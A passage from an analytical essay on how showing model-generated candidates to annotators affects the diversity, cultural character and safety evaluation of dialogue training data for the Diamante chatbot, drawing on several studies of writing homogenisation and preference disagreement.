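Training lowered both diversity scores, and Distinct-1 fell by about 13 percent of its original value. The annotators' replies were the most varied of the three sets even though they came from the interface, so it is hard to blame the drop on the interface making annotators repeat the model's ideas. Their replies might have been more varied without candidates, but Lu and colleagues had no unaided replies to compare them with.

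The preference scorer may also have reduced variety. If it favours a certain style, such as a friendly comment followed by a question, the chatbot will use that style more often than its annotators did. The scores don't include a model trained with SFT alone, which would have helped separate the scorer's effect from that of the demonstrations.

Length could also explain some of the drop. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, point out that the ratio of different words to total words falls as texts get longer, because common words recur. If PLATO-XL's 100 replies averaged 14 words and the trained model's averaged 17, their Distinct-1 scores would imply about 459 different words for PLATO-XL and 484 for the trained model, so the trained model would have a larger vocabulary despite its lower score. Lu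 and colleagues don't report the lengths, but raters found the trained model's replies more informative.

A proper test would train one model on replies written with candidates and another on unaided replies to the same contexts, then sample from both in the same way. It should also count distinct ideas, because "My cat eats hairballs, too" and "Mine swallows fur as well" share almost no words but make the same point.

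### When many writers share one model

Experiments on writing tools come closer to showing whether candidates make different people's text more alike. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer completed one essay unaided, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When using a model, writers could press a key to see five continuations, which they could accept, edit or reject. They accepted a continuation about 70 percent of the time with either model, and each model supplied roughly a third of the text in the essays written with it.

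The researchers reduced each essay to its key points and measured its overlap with the others on the same topic, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.154 for unaided essays, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. That increase came mainly from the model's own text, since the phrases that people typed themselves were about as varied as those in unaided essays.

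This is mildly reassuring for Diamante, because PLATO-XL had no training on human feedback when it generated the candidates, which makes it more like GPT-3. The finished chatbot is more like InstructGPT, so if it supplied the candidates for a second round, annotators might produce better but less varied replies. One comparison of two models is weak evidence for this, but a developer could easily check it by measuring how similar the candidates are before each round.

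A newer experiment gave some participants choices closer to Diamante's three actions. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to invent metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group worked unaided. Another first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could adopt, adapt or ignore. A third group wrote their own metaphor before seeing five suggested explanations for it.

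The table shows how closely each metaphor resembled the average of the others on the same subject. A lower figure means more variety.

| Writers | Unaided | Saw five metaphors first | Wrote their own metaphor first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Seeing suggestions first clearly made people's metaphors more alike, while writing their own first made no significant difference. Without suggestions, the non-native speakers, who had 34 native languages between them, wrote more varied metaphors than the native speakers. This difference was no longer detectable with suggestions, although a direct test of whether the suggestions had reduced it was inconclusive.

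Other people rated the metaphors written with suggestions as more fitting and better explained. Someone who checked annotators' replies one at a time would therefore notice the improvement but miss the loss of variety. Dong and Yakura's paper is a preprint about very short texts, but earlier work found similar effects. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of research papers on human-computer interaction, cites an experiment in which a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes another in which each ChatGPT user had more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because the model proposed similar ones to different people.

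Suggestions can also make people write more like members of another culture. Agarwal and colleagues asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write a request to their boss for leave. Some received short completions from GPT-4o, which often proposed pizza or sushi as the food and Christmas as the festival. Indian participants accepted an average of 25 percent of suggestions per task, compared with 19 percent for Americans, but they also modified suggestions in more of their tasks. Their essays became more like the Americans', and some described Indian food and festivals as an outsider would.

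For dialogue, this is a reason not to assume that a revised reply reflects the annotator's own culture. She may change "Christmas" to "Diwali" but keep the rest of a sentence she would never have written.

### Similar models and divided readers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models often give similar answers, so using more models may not add much variety. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They compared the meanings of the answers on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

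Random pairs of answers from the whole collection had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues warn that this only gives a sense of the scale, since answers to the same request should naturally have more in common. Different models' answers to the same request still had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Most of the models' metaphors for time compared it to a river, and a smaller group involved a weaver. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

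People's preferences were much less uniform. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people say which answer was better in each of 500 pairs, and the raters often disagreed. Automatic scorers matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality.

Diamante usually has one annotator's decision per turn, so its data don't show whether nearly everyone shares a preference or people are divided. If 60 percent of people prefer one reply and 40 percent prefer another, a randomly chosen annotator has a 40 percent chance of favouring the minority's reply. The preference scorer then learns from the annotator's choice as if everyone had made it. With enough similar turns, it may learn what the majority prefers, but it can't learn that a large minority prefers something else.

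### Replies to provocation

Lu and colleagues tested one kind of situation that Diamante's training conversations avoid, using the 1,000 examples in which annotators had provoked PLATO-XL into an unsafe reply and then amended it. They chose the sensitive subjects, including regional discrimination and ethnic division, according to Chinese cultural and social norms.

Crowdworkers then judged replies to 100 of these contexts, chosen at random. They rated 76 percent of the trained model's replies safe and none of PLATO-XL's.

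The zero results from how the researchers gathered the examples. Suppose annotators had sent PLATO-XL 3,000 provocative messages and it had replied unsafely to a third of them. Only those 1,000 would have entered the test, so PLATO-XL would score 0 percent even though it had answered the other 2,000 safely. The raters probably saw the original unsafe replies, because a new random sample would likely have included some safe ones. The 76-point gap therefore overstates the improvement.

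The trained model's score is more informative on its own, though with 100 replies the true figure could plausibly be between 67 and 83 percent. The score suggests that the model learned something about safety from ordinary conversations, but about a quarter of its replies were unsafe, even though the annotators had aimed their provocations at PLATO-XL's weak points rather than the trained model's.

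A second test used all 1,000 examples and compared each unsafe reply with its amended version. The trained scorer ranked the safe version first in 80.7 percent of cases, while PLATO-XL's generation probability did so in only 2.7 percent. This baseline is again unfair, because PLATO-XL had written the unsafe replies. Random guessing, which would be right half the time, is a better baseline. Even so, the scorer may have partly detected human editing rather than safety, since a person had edited every safe reply.

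A fairer test would have people provoke both models separately, under the same instructions and without knowing which model they were talking to, and would count the unsafe replies per attempt. The amended replies would also make good training data, because they cover situations that the main dataset lacks. A developer could train on 800 of them and keep 200 for testing.

### Widening the coverage

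For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues used 17 models and always took the two replies to a prompt from different models. Running more models costs the developer more, and *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) raises the possibility that extra assistants will distract writers. Because models can be quite similar, it is worth generating candidates for 100 contexts and counting the different ideas before committing to several models.

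In the cost comparison's invented timings, a reply takes 30 seconds to write unaided and 27.2 seconds with candidates shown. At those rates, hiding the candidates on a tenth of Diamante's turns would add only about seven hours of work in total. The larger loss would be the roughly 62,000 preference pairs that those turns would no longer produce.

Another option is to have annotators write a reply before seeing the candidates, much like Dong and Yakura's third group. This would take around 40 seconds per turn because annotators both write and read, but it would still collect preferences. An annotator who abandons her own reply for a candidate gives unusually good evidence that she likes it. She should not polish her reply with the model's wording. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, the metaphors stayed varied, but the text became more alike once the researchers included the explanations.

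Bringing Diamante's 13 smallest categories up to 200 conversations each would take about 1,850 more conversations, making the dataset 27 percent larger. Annotators would also have to write about subjects they don't know. It is probably better to let them choose the topic but give them a situation, such as a friend who has failed an exam and doesn't want advice. Almost anyone can write that conversation, and gaps in situations are harder to fill later than gaps in topics because no tagger has counted the situations.

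A project can collect more than one final reply for some contexts. If five people reply independently to 5 percent of the contexts, the project pays for 20 percent more replies. The conversation continues from only one of the five, but all of them can serve as demonstrations. The developer shouldn't mark the other four as worse than the one that was continued, because nobody compared them.

The same applies when several people judge the same candidates. Wang and colleagues discarded examples on which even the three closest judgements differed widely, partly because such disagreement suggested that the task was too subjective. This produces a cleaner general scorer but removes the examples that show where people want different things. Zhang and colleagues kept individual judgements in their released dataset, which has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts.

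Two datasets recruited more widely. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Zhang and colleagues' dataset involved 3,603 people in five countries, who were paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country. At those rates, Diamante's replies would cost roughly $19,000 to $62,000 if each took 27.2 seconds, not counting training and checks.

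The main drawback of a very large group of annotators is the time needed to train them. If each annotator needs two hours of training, 147 people take 294 hours, while 1,000 people take 2,000 hours, nearly three times as long as writing all the replies. A project of Diamante's size would do better to recruit a few hundred people from different regions and age groups than thousands from wherever they are easiest to find.

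Simulated annotators are a poor substitute for human ones. Dong and Yakura gave three language models the backgrounds of their real participants, and every simulated group was less varied than every human group. In the main comparison, the most varied simulated group reached only 75 percent of the diversity of the people who wrote unaided.

Recruiting a wider range of annotators may also achieve little if they all read the same seven candidates before writing. A developer who has paid for annotators with different backgrounds should therefore give them a larger share of the turns where no candidates are shown.
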